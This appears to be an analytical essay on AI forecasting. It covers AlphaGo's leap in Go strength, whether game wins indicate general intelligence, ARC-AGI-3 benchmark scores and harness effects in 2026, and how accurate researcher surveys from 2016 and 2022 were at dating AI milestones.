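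Rival programs were also improving, like AlphaGo, by using deep neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. Programmers had begun trying these in late 2014. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a Facebook program that combined such a network with Monte Carlo tree search. It won all 250 games against Pachi, a strong open-source program, while simulating half as many games per move. A larger version held a stable 5-dan rank on the KGS online server, which Brundage notes was two or three dan better than a few months before. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly also because of neural networks.

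These advances show that others were pursuing methods similar to AlphaGo's, but not that rival programs were as strong as AlphaGo. Zen reached the rank of 7-dan three months after AlphaGo had beaten a professional.

Brundage then asked how much of AlphaGo's strength came from better ideas and how much from three other things:

- **Hardware:** AlphaGo used far more computing power than earlier Go programs.
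- **Data:** it learned from some 30 million positions in games by strong amateurs on KGS. He had not checked what rivals used, but thought that this collection might have helped.
- **Effort:** between 15 and 20 people worked on it, including specialists in computer Go, while Facebook had one or two.

Brundage argued that part of the jump was unsurprising, because a large team with a large budget should make faster progress than a hobbyist. In his view, comparing the largest version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes two track records, one for small teams with little computing power and one for large teams with a lot of it.

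The data adjustment has held up the least well. Brundage wrote that nobody would know how much the human games mattered until DeepMind trained a version without them. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and surpassed every earlier version of AlphaGo within 40 days.

### Elo ratings and the hardware figures

The hardware argument depends on Elo ratings, which turn results between players into a single number for each. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the chance that the stronger player wins is

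P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 230 points gives 79%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with about one amateur dan. (The formula printed in their paper has *e* where this one has 10. That would make a 230-point lead worth only 64%, which contradicts their own figure of 79%, so the printed version is presumably a slip.)

They rated several versions of AlphaGo on a scale that fixed Fan Hui at 2,908. CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are graphics chips that run neural networks quickly:

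| Player | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | – | – | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Brundage pointed out that with one GPU AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Its lead over Crazy Stone was 252 points, or about one dan. The real gap may be larger, because the AlphaGo versions in the hardware test had two seconds per move while Crazy Stone had five. He also stressed the size of the largest version, which had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. That version was used only in the hardware test, and the one that beat Fan Hui had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

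The full set of ratings supports his argument less than the ratings for the smallest and largest hardware setups alone. Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, while going from 8 GPUs to 280, with forty times as many CPUs, added only 278. A single machine with two GPUs was already about 800 points, or three and a half dan, ahead of Crazy Stone. The large cluster mattered for the match because AlphaGo on one machine was only about as strong as Fan Hui, but it accounts for only a small part of AlphaGo's lead over other programs.

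The older programs couldn't have used the GPUs anyway, because they had no large neural networks to run on them. AlphaGo had a policy network, which suggested promising moves, and a value network, which estimated who would win from a given position. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs, and DeepMind then improved a copy of it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned from 30 million positions in those self-played games. The tree search used the policy network to decide which moves to explore, and averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

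Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with parts removed. With neither network, it scored 1,457 on the same 48 CPUs, well below Crazy Stone. With the policy network alone and no search, it scored 1,517. Brundage was therefore wrong to write that AlphaGo outperformed all existing programs even without tree search. The version that outperformed them, at 2,177, used no simulated games but still searched. AlphaGo's strength came from combining the networks with search, and that combination needed at least a little modern hardware.

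### The case for a real jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, draws the opposite lesson. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he grants that AlphaGo contained little that was new, but says that it "broke trends on Go performance". He argues that a small advance in technique can produce a large jump in results, so progress can be abrupt even when it has many precursors.

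AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers a way to measure such claims by expressing a discontinuity, or sudden jump in progress, as the number of years that progress would have taken at the earlier rate. AI Impacts calls 10 to 100 years moderate and more than 100 large. Chess programs showed no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Go is not among the completed cases, although AI Impacts had called it "particularly important" to check, with an adjustment for hardware, in a project list reproduced in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*.

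The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, or about 5.3 dan. Programs gained about 1.2 stones a year from 2008 to 2013, and at that rate AlphaGo's lead equals a little over four years of progress. Progress was slower over a longer period. Handtalk, the leading program of 1997, played at about 6 kyu by computer-go.info's method, and Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on KGS by 2015. At that rate of 11 grades in 18 years, AlphaGo's lead equals almost nine years of progress. Both rough estimates fall short of AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity, before any adjustment for hardware.

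The answer depends heavily on the period used to measure earlier progress. Zen reached 6 dan on KGS in 2012, and Crazy Stone's best rank was still 6 dan in 2015. Almost any improvement would look enormous compared with the lack of progress over those three years.

Games on equal hardware and DeepMind's internal records would help settle the question. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's, and thought Facebook's program would make the best comparison, but Facebook had taken it offline. If the older programs had come close to AlphaGo, its lead would have been mostly due to spending on hardware. Issawiki asks how many designs DeepMind's team tried and how good the second-best one was. If each version improved only a little on the last, progress would have looked like a jump only to outsiders, who saw nothing between Zen's three-stone win and the announcement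 in January 2016.

Based on the available figures, AlphaGo probably arrived a few years earlier than a careful observer would have predicted in mid-2015. Brundage also allowed for a gap of about that size. Only people who ignored the handicap record had reason to think AlphaGo was decades ahead of the evidence.

### Thirty years of slow progress and a sudden finish

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, written for AI Impacts, Grace (2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. She dates the start to no later than 1987, by which time programs were probably better than human beginners, and the end to 2017. AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie in May 2017 did not prove that it was the better player, but the October version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its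 games against Ke Jie, the October version should have won more than half.

The starting date is much less certain, because early programs rarely played in rated tournaments. The British Go Association says the first known program, from 1968, could barely beat a beginner, though another from 1971 lost to a novice. If 1968 is the right start, the climb took 49 years.

This slow climb could still end in a finish that looked sudden, because professionals occupy only a narrow band at the top of the human range. On computer-go.info's scale, a professional grade is worth a third of a stone, so the weakest professional is less than three stones below the strongest. At 1.2 stones a year, a program would pass through the professional range in a little over two years. AlphaGo took 19 months to go from beating Fan Hui to beating Ke Jie.

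A match also turns gradual improvement into a yes-or-no result. A program's chance of winning a best-of-five match rises from 9% when it is rated 200 points below the champion to 91% when it is rated 200 points above. That 400-point gain is less than two amateur dan, or about eighteen months of progress at the rate of 2008 to 2013.

AlphaGo's odds against Lee Sedol changed quickly. Brundage put Lee at around 3,500 Elo, which would have given the October 2015 version of AlphaGo about an 11% chance of winning each game. But he extended the relationship between hardware and rating to the longer thinking time of the Lee match, got a rating close to Lee's, and added that DeepMind was still improving the program. He concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance", and it won the match a week later.

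## What does success at a game show about general intelligence?

Forecasters cared about chess and Go mainly because they took a win at either as a sign that general AI was near. Forecasts that use a game this way can be wrong about when a machine will win and, separately, about how soon general AI will follow. With chess, the two errors have been about equally large. Deep Blue won 30 years after Simon's deadline, and 29 years later people still dispute whether any machine is generally intelligent.

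### Chess as the key to intelligence

Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck on the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s, who believed that a few underlying principles governed all intelligent behaviour and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. Great chess requires the principles behind all intelligent behaviour.
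2. Anyone who builds a machine that plays great chess has therefore found those principles.
3. Researchers can then apply the same principles to every other task that needs intelligence.
4. A chess champion would therefore be close to a general mind.

This was a reasonable belief in 1957, because every strong chess player had been a person who could also read, cook and hold a conversation.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck object that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. This is good evidence that chess skill doesn't measure how clever a person is, but it doesn't refute the first premise. An otherwise unexceptional grandmaster still has the ordinary human abilities that no machine had, and playing great chess might have required them.

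Deep Blue refuted the idea that playing chess well requires general intelligence. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. It was the best chess player in the world but could not play draughts. A forecaster in 1957 who correctly predicted that a computer would master chess in 1997, and inferred that general AI would arrive with it, would still have been badly wrong about general AI.

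Suppose a generally intelligent machine would certainly win at chess, and a machine without general intelligence would win with probability *s*. By Bayes' rule, a win multiplies the odds that the machine is generally intelligent by 1/*s*. If *s* is 0.01, odds of 1 to 10 become 10 to 1. If *s* is 0.8, they become only 1 to 8. Early AI researchers assumed that *s* was close to zero because they couldn't think of a way to win without general intelligence, but failing to think of one is weak evidence that none exists.

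### Hofstadter's prediction

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter turned the first premise into a prediction. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he wrote that some programs might beat everyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" and not only chess players. He imagined one that was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter used failed predictions of when computers would master chess to illustrate Hofstadter's law, which holds that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for the law. His own error was to think that a program would need general intelligence to beat the best human players.

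In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov for the first time, but lost the match. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said that Kasparov might well be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

He changed his mind again much later. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that computers had reached one goal after another that he had thought beyond them, from chess and Go to translation and even writing poetry, and that this had shaken some of his core beliefs. By then language models could talk about poetry, as his imaginary chess program did, though they had not gained that ability through chess.

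### Moved goalposts and poor proxies

AI researchers have long complained that people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In his 1979 book, Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a well-known version of this complaint, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If people discount every achievement this way, no result can persuade them that a machine is intelligent.

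Skeptics accused of changing the test once a machine passes it usually reply that the task was always a poor proxy for intelligence. People need intelligence to play chess, so chess looked like a test of intelligence, but it was only a test for players who work the way people do. On this view, the skeptics are correcting an earlier mistake about what the task measures.

Some critics never thought that winning a particular game required intelligence, while others decide this only after a program wins. It therefore helps to check whether a critic set the criterion before seeing the result. Someone who said in 1990 that a chess champion need not be intelligent had good reason to be unimpressed when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the same objection needs more justification from someone who first thought of it after the match.

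Hofstadter fails this test, since he dropped his criterion after Deep Blue won. But he openly said he had been wrong, and he had evidence beyond his own reluctance to call the machine intelligent. In 1979 he had predicted that a champion program would do more than play chess, and Deep Blue could only play chess. A late change of criterion is therefore grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove bad faith. The next step is to check whether the machine lacks something the critic had said it would have.

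Brundage does better on Go. The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, he wrote down how he would interpret either outcome. A win should raise people's confidence that AlphaGo's learning methods would keep improving with more computing power. A loss might mean that those methods were less suited to some kinds of thinking. He added that neither AlphaGo nor its predecessors amounted to much progress toward a general system. He already had some evidence, since AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, but he set limits on what a win over Lee could prove before the match began.

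### General methods and general systems

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, claimed that AlphaGo was more general than Deep Blue because its techniques were general-purpose. Brundage partly agreed, but pointed out that specialists in computer Go had shaped the design and that the tree search used some hand-written knowledge of the game. He added that the victory would have meant more if DeepMind had simply applied its existing program for Atari video games to Go. Most importantly, he argued that the field was finding "general approaches for building narrow systems". Progress on methods that can produce good players for many different games need not bring the field much closer to a general system, meaning one trained player that can handle them all.

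DeepMind's later programs came close to what Brundage had asked for. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used no human games and dropped most of the hand-written knowledge. Later that year Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero, which used one method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and started with only the rules. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs in the world.

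In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced MuZero, which started without most of the rules as well. The program received the legal moves in the current position, but it had to learn from experience where they would lead. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

| System | What its makers supplied | Games | One trained system for all of them? |
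|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Rules and a hand-tuned formula | Chess | Only one game |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Rules, human games and some Go knowledge | Go | Only one game |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Rules | Go | Only one game |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Rules | Go, chess, shogi | No |
| MuZero, 2019 | Legal moves and the score | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games | No |

The last column barely changes in 22 years. DeepMind trained a fresh copy of AlphaZero or MuZero for each game, and the copy that beat Stockfish could not play Go at all. These programs are good evidence that AI will quickly master other games with a clear score and unlimited practice once someone makes the effort. They provide little evidence about tasks where practice is slow or there is no clear score.

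Language models are different because one trained model attempts every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images alone, beat the card game *Slay the Spire* by operating a computer, and got through the first stages of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. According to OpenAI, the same model also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, whereas no version of AlphaZero could both play games and solve such a problem.

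A language model could still be using shortcuts to finish *Pokémon FireRed*, which came out in 2004, because it has probably read some of the many online guides to the game. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better test because it came out after the end of GPT-5.6 Sol's training data. The researcher Ethan Mollick showed the model beating one of that game's randomised daily challenges. However, the game is a sequel to a famous one, and people chose to share these demonstrations without a count of the failures.

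### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small games, is meant to prevent such shortcuts. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. Earlier ARC benchmarks used static puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. The AI is told essentially only that it is playing a game and should win.

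The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers kept out other kinds of knowledge. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. Beyond the introductory levels, random moves must almost never succeed. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and be no more than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too alike. Only 25 of the games are public, and the other 110 are harder.

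Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level that the AI finishes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

where the human number is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1%. The score can slightly exceed 100% on a level, but not for a whole game. Later levels count for more, so that in a game with five levels the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last one-third.

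When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. An AI could get about the same score by matching the median human on the first level of four of the 55 games and failing everything else. The Decoder's early report *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when models were compared with the second-best human instead of the median one. ARC Prize had adopted the easier median standard by April, well before any model did well, so it did not change the rule to suit a winner.

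Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date | Model | Score on the semi-private games | Test set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

The semi-private games are the 55 that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the July record, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both September results.

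### Why one model got two scores

The two results for Astra come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, stores its past work and carries out its actions.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. As OpenAI explained in July, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn from a list of its moves and some brief notes, without the reasoning behind them.

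The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and replaces the record with a summary when it gets too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, these two changes had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. They matter so much that Astra scored 96.7% with them even when ARC Prize turned off its reasoning setting.

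Which score to use depends on the question. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. For measuring progress, the better comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still about an eightfold rise.

The 99.9% figure seems the fairer measure of what Astra can do, because the people who set the human standard remembered their own thoughts between moves. The adapter also contains no ideas about how to play, unlike some harnesses built for this benchmark. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Such harnesses help a model much as grandmasters helped Deep Blue, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives the Duke result as a reason for keeping them out of the official scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims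 GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts the general settings provided that everyone reports them and the cost clearly.

Even the lower score may be better than an average person's. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people in ten finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra played. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, and it acknowledges that Astra has reached human-level efficiency.

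### Saturation without general AI

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that its score is too close to the ceiling for the benchmark to measure further improvement. That is correct when Astra runs with the Provider Adapter. TNW reports that OpenAI also declared the AGI era because of the result. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that evidence of AGI was lacking.

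ARC Prize stated its position in advance, which weakens the charge that it moved the goalposts. It says it made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI. It also wrote in its paper that the gap between AI and general intelligence was a "moving target" that would need new benchmarks as AI improved. The limits it now cites, such as fixed rules and clear endings, were part of the design from the start. OpenAI has a similar defense of the harness, because it argued for these memory settings in July, five weeks before Astra's results, although it had already seen its own low scores.

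If the target always moves, no score can ever count as success. Chollet offered a stopping point in December 2024, when he wrote that general AI will have arrived once people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. People can apply this test, though the result depends on how hard they look for such tasks.

The rise may also reflect more than general ability. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train its model on them, and ARC Prize can't inspect the training data. Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's score, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training a plausible explanation. It also reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains. A model trained this way would still be a general system, but its score would partly measure a deliberately trained skill.

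Astra's other results were less dramatic. TNW reports that Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It did better than the older model on long knowledge-work tasks and worse on some others, including scientific programming. The index itself may partly explain the unchanged score, since Artificial Analysis soon replaced it with a version that had harder tasks and more private test sets.

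One observation does point toward generality. In another harness, which let Astra write and run code, ARC Prize saw it build its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Human engineers did that work for Deep Blue and AlphaGo, whereas Astra, a general system, built the specialised programs itself, though only for small games with fixed rules.

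By late 2026, other models had also scored highly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list gives one score per model, so these scores can't be compared with Astra's 62.7% without knowing which harness produced them.

Other new models on the same list still fail almost completely, including some that do well on the older puzzles:

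| Model, October–November 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 as a test of the ability to learn new things, and language models did poorly on it for five years. Inkling 2 Small scores within two points of Gemini 4 Carbon on it, yet scores 2.55% on games that also require learning something new. Some of that difference may be due to memory settings. But a forecaster who had treated ARC-AGI-1 as the decisive test of general intelligence would have rated the two models almost equally.

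## How well did AI researchers date specific tasks?

The best-known predictions about chess and Go came from a handful of people. AI Impacts' 2016 survey collected predictions from 352 machine-learning researchers about when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, including folding laundry, playing Angry Birds, writing a bestselling novel and winning the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students.

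### The 2016 forecasts

Everyone who took part had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning within a year's work for a top laboratory. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Levermore lists the median answers to the first version of the question, in years from 2016. These are some of them:

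| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Write a high-school essay that gets high marks | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| Beat the best humans in a 5 km race | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Write a song that could pass for Taylor Swift's | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 5 | 10 | 20 |
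| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Win the Putnam | 15 | 35 | 55 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 10 | 50 | 90 |

The same three dates appear for tasks as different as a running race, a pop song and the laws of physics. Across the full list, 15 tasks have a median of exactly ten years, and 13 of those have a 10% date of exactly five years. Many respondents probably picked a round number that sounded about right instead of working out a date for each task.

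Far fewer than 352 people estimated a date for each task. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organisers put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so they could fit more in. Those figures are for the 2023 survey, but the 2016 survey was very similar. If the shares were the same in 2016, about 18 to 176 people answered each of these questions.

### Levermore's score

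Levermore counted ten tasks as finished as of February 2023, while the researchers' dates implied about nine. He estimated the nine by giving each task a rough probability of being finished by then, based on its three dates, and adding up the probabilities.

The total looks excellent, but it hides two errors that partly cancel. By the five-and-a-half-year point he used, eight tasks had passed their median dates:

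| | Done | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| Median date passed (8 tasks) | 4: poker, grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering factual questions | 4: StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari games after 20 minutes' training, laundry |
| Median date still ahead (24 tasks) | 6: making video from a photograph, transcribing speech, simple Python code, two kinds of open-ended question, explaining its moves in a game | 18 |

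Levermore's probabilities imply that about five of the eight tasks in the top row should have been done, and about four of the 24 in the bottom row. In fact, four in the top row and six in the bottom row were done. So the researchers were slightly too optimistic about the tasks they expected soon and too pessimistic about the rest. Levermore also noticed that AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

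He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. He rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which makes the score easy to reproduce. The six early tasks all count as things that happened after a 10% forecast, so each adds 0.81 to the total squared error. Together they make up about 70% of it.

Levermore then tested whether the researchers would have done better if they had been more cautious or more optimistic overall. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 raised the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ slightly), and dividing every wait by 1.5 raised it to 0.29. He concluded that the researchers' dates deserve some trust, and that estimates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away deserve less.

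This conclusion depends heavily on the rounding. Many tasks had a 10% date of five years, just inside Levermore's cutoff, so even a small delay pushes them below the 10% mark. Replacing the rounding with straight lines drawn from zero through each task's three dates gives scores of about 0.22 for the real dates, 0.23 for the later ones and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The real dates still score best, but only narrowly. If AI had done three more of the tasks with ten-year dates, which is within his margin of error, the earlier dates would have scored best.

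He also tested whether the researchers knew which tasks would come first. He shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a score of 0.31, much worse than the 0.21 for the unshuffled forecasts. But he reports only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles, using his rounding, is about 0.27. The researchers' ordering was therefore better than chance, though by less than his result suggests.

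The researchers' ordering of the tasks was also not accurate enough to justify their confidence in it. Someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks to succeed, but had no idea which, could have given each a probability of 28% and scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers.

### Where the graders disagreed

In the Asterisk article, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander graded the same 32 tasks a few months later. He and Levermore agreed on whether AI had done 31 of them. The exception was the high-school essay, which Alexander counted as done in 2023 and Levermore didn't count as done. Levermore had found no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and knew of a teacher who gave two of its history essays 9 out of 20 or less.

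The essay task shows how much a score can depend on the scoring method. Its median date was 2023, so Alexander counted it as a perfect hit. If Levermore had counted the task as done, it would have been one of the panel's worst misses, and the researchers' Brier score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.24. This is because his cutoff came a year and a half before the median date, and he rounded a forecast somewhere between 10% and 50% down to 10%.

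Other verdicts were hard to decide. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human StarCraft players but not the champions. Levermore first counted StarCraft as done, then reversed his decision. He also decided that AI could explain its moves in a game after all. Early versions of his post give a Brier score of 0.19 instead of 0.21 because they predate this second change.

The Python task required a system to write a standard sorting program when given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. Language models' training data already contained many such programs. Levermore took "given" to mean what the system receives after training, so he counted the task as done, though a stricter reader would not.

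Alexander and Levermore also treated short delays differently. Alexander counted six tasks as late in his even split, but by the dates in his table, eight were late. AI still hadn't done five of them after their median dates had passed, and it had done the other three six months to a year after theirs. Alexander presumably counted some of the short delays as on time. Levermore's method allows a year for a laboratory to do the work, so he counted the predictions for all three completed tasks as met.

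When Alexander reviewed the forecasts, only three of the 32 tasks had reached the researchers' 90% dates, so only those three could have missed the forecast range by being late. This makes it less impressive than he thought that only one task, Angry Birds, fell outside the range between the 10% and 90% dates.

### The same questions six years later

Alexander's admiration ended with the next survey. In summer 2022 AI Impacts put the same questions to researchers from the same two conferences, and about 740 replied. Only 45 of them had taken part in 2016. Alexander's tables make it possible to compare the two sets of median dates:

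| Task | Done, in his judgement | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group unfamiliar objects | 2021 | mid-2020 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a high-school essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
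| Win the Putnam | not by mid-2023 | 2051 | 2027 |
| Prove top-journal theorems | not by mid-2023 | 2066 | 2037 |

AI had already done three of these tasks when the researchers predicted future dates for them. For example, a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that to take until 2027.

Alexander, writing in 2023, found that nine tasks had come earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none later. No task could have been late by then, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. He may also have undercounted the early tasks. His table for the 2022 survey lists speech transcription and video from a new angle as not done, though his table for the 2016 survey gives completion dates for both.

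The early arrivals still reflect a serious forecasting failure. Eight of the nine tasks were achieved before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever have been achieved that early.

Alexander's explanation is that people give a length of time that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the year. If they say "six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and the task is done in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, though neither was based on much knowledge of the task. To test this, he measured how far each median date had moved between the surveys. The dates would have stayed the same if researchers had been predicting a fixed date, and moved six years later if they had been repeating a fixed waiting time. The typical date moved three years later, halfway between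 the two.

A sensible forecaster may well move a task's date back while the task remains undone, as in the earlier example of someone whose expected date for general AI is always twenty years away. A later date therefore doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was bad. Moving the date back is harder to defend for tasks that AI had already done.

The average of three years also obscures the pattern in the answers. In 2022, 16 of the 32 tasks had a median of 2027, exactly five years away. Eight of those had been exactly ten years away in 2016, so their predicted dates moved only from 2026 to 2027. The respondents had noticed that these tasks were closer, but many apparently just moved from one round number of years to the next. The largest changes were in mathematics, where the predicted dates moved 24 years earlier for the Putnam and 29 years earlier for proving theorems publishable in top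 journals. The 2022 panel therefore recognized progress, even though it predicted that some tasks AI could already do were years away.

### Were the repeated tasks a trick question?

Some respondents may have given the worst of these answers because they misunderstood the questions. The 2022 survey included tasks that AI had already achieved because AI Impacts wanted it to match the first survey. A respondent asked when AI would win at poker might reasonably have thought the question too easy to take literally, and assumed it meant something harder than what Pluribus had done. A few people did answer zero.

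Alexander checked this with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. According to the judges he used, it achieved five more of the tasks. AI had not publicly done these tasks when the researchers answered, so nobody could have read them as trick questions. The right answer was about three months, but the median forecasts were between four and ten years. Confusion about finished tasks therefore can't explain the whole failure.

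Alexander's check is good, but it has two weaknesses. He selected tasks that AI could do almost immediately after the survey, and forecasts for tasks chosen that way will nearly always look too slow. The five forecasts also aren't independent, since a researcher who failed to foresee one good chatbot would have been wrong about all of them.

The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve the listed tasks correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't, perhaps because no laboratory had seriously tried.

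This casts doubt on the 2016 result as well. ChatGPT completed several of the tasks that the 2016 panel dated correctly in late 2022, when the next panel thought they were still years away. Unless the field had become worse at forecasting in six years, luck probably explains part of the 2016 panel's score.

### How the wording changed the dates

Researchers' dates and probabilities for the same task were inconsistent, which is evidence of guesswork however the tasks are graded. In 2016, researchers who gave a date for AI grouping unfamiliar objects saw a 50% chance of it by about 2020. According to Alexander, those who gave a probability for 2026 also said 50%. For a song good enough to reach the American top forty, the median date was ten years away, but the median probability within ten years was 27.5%.

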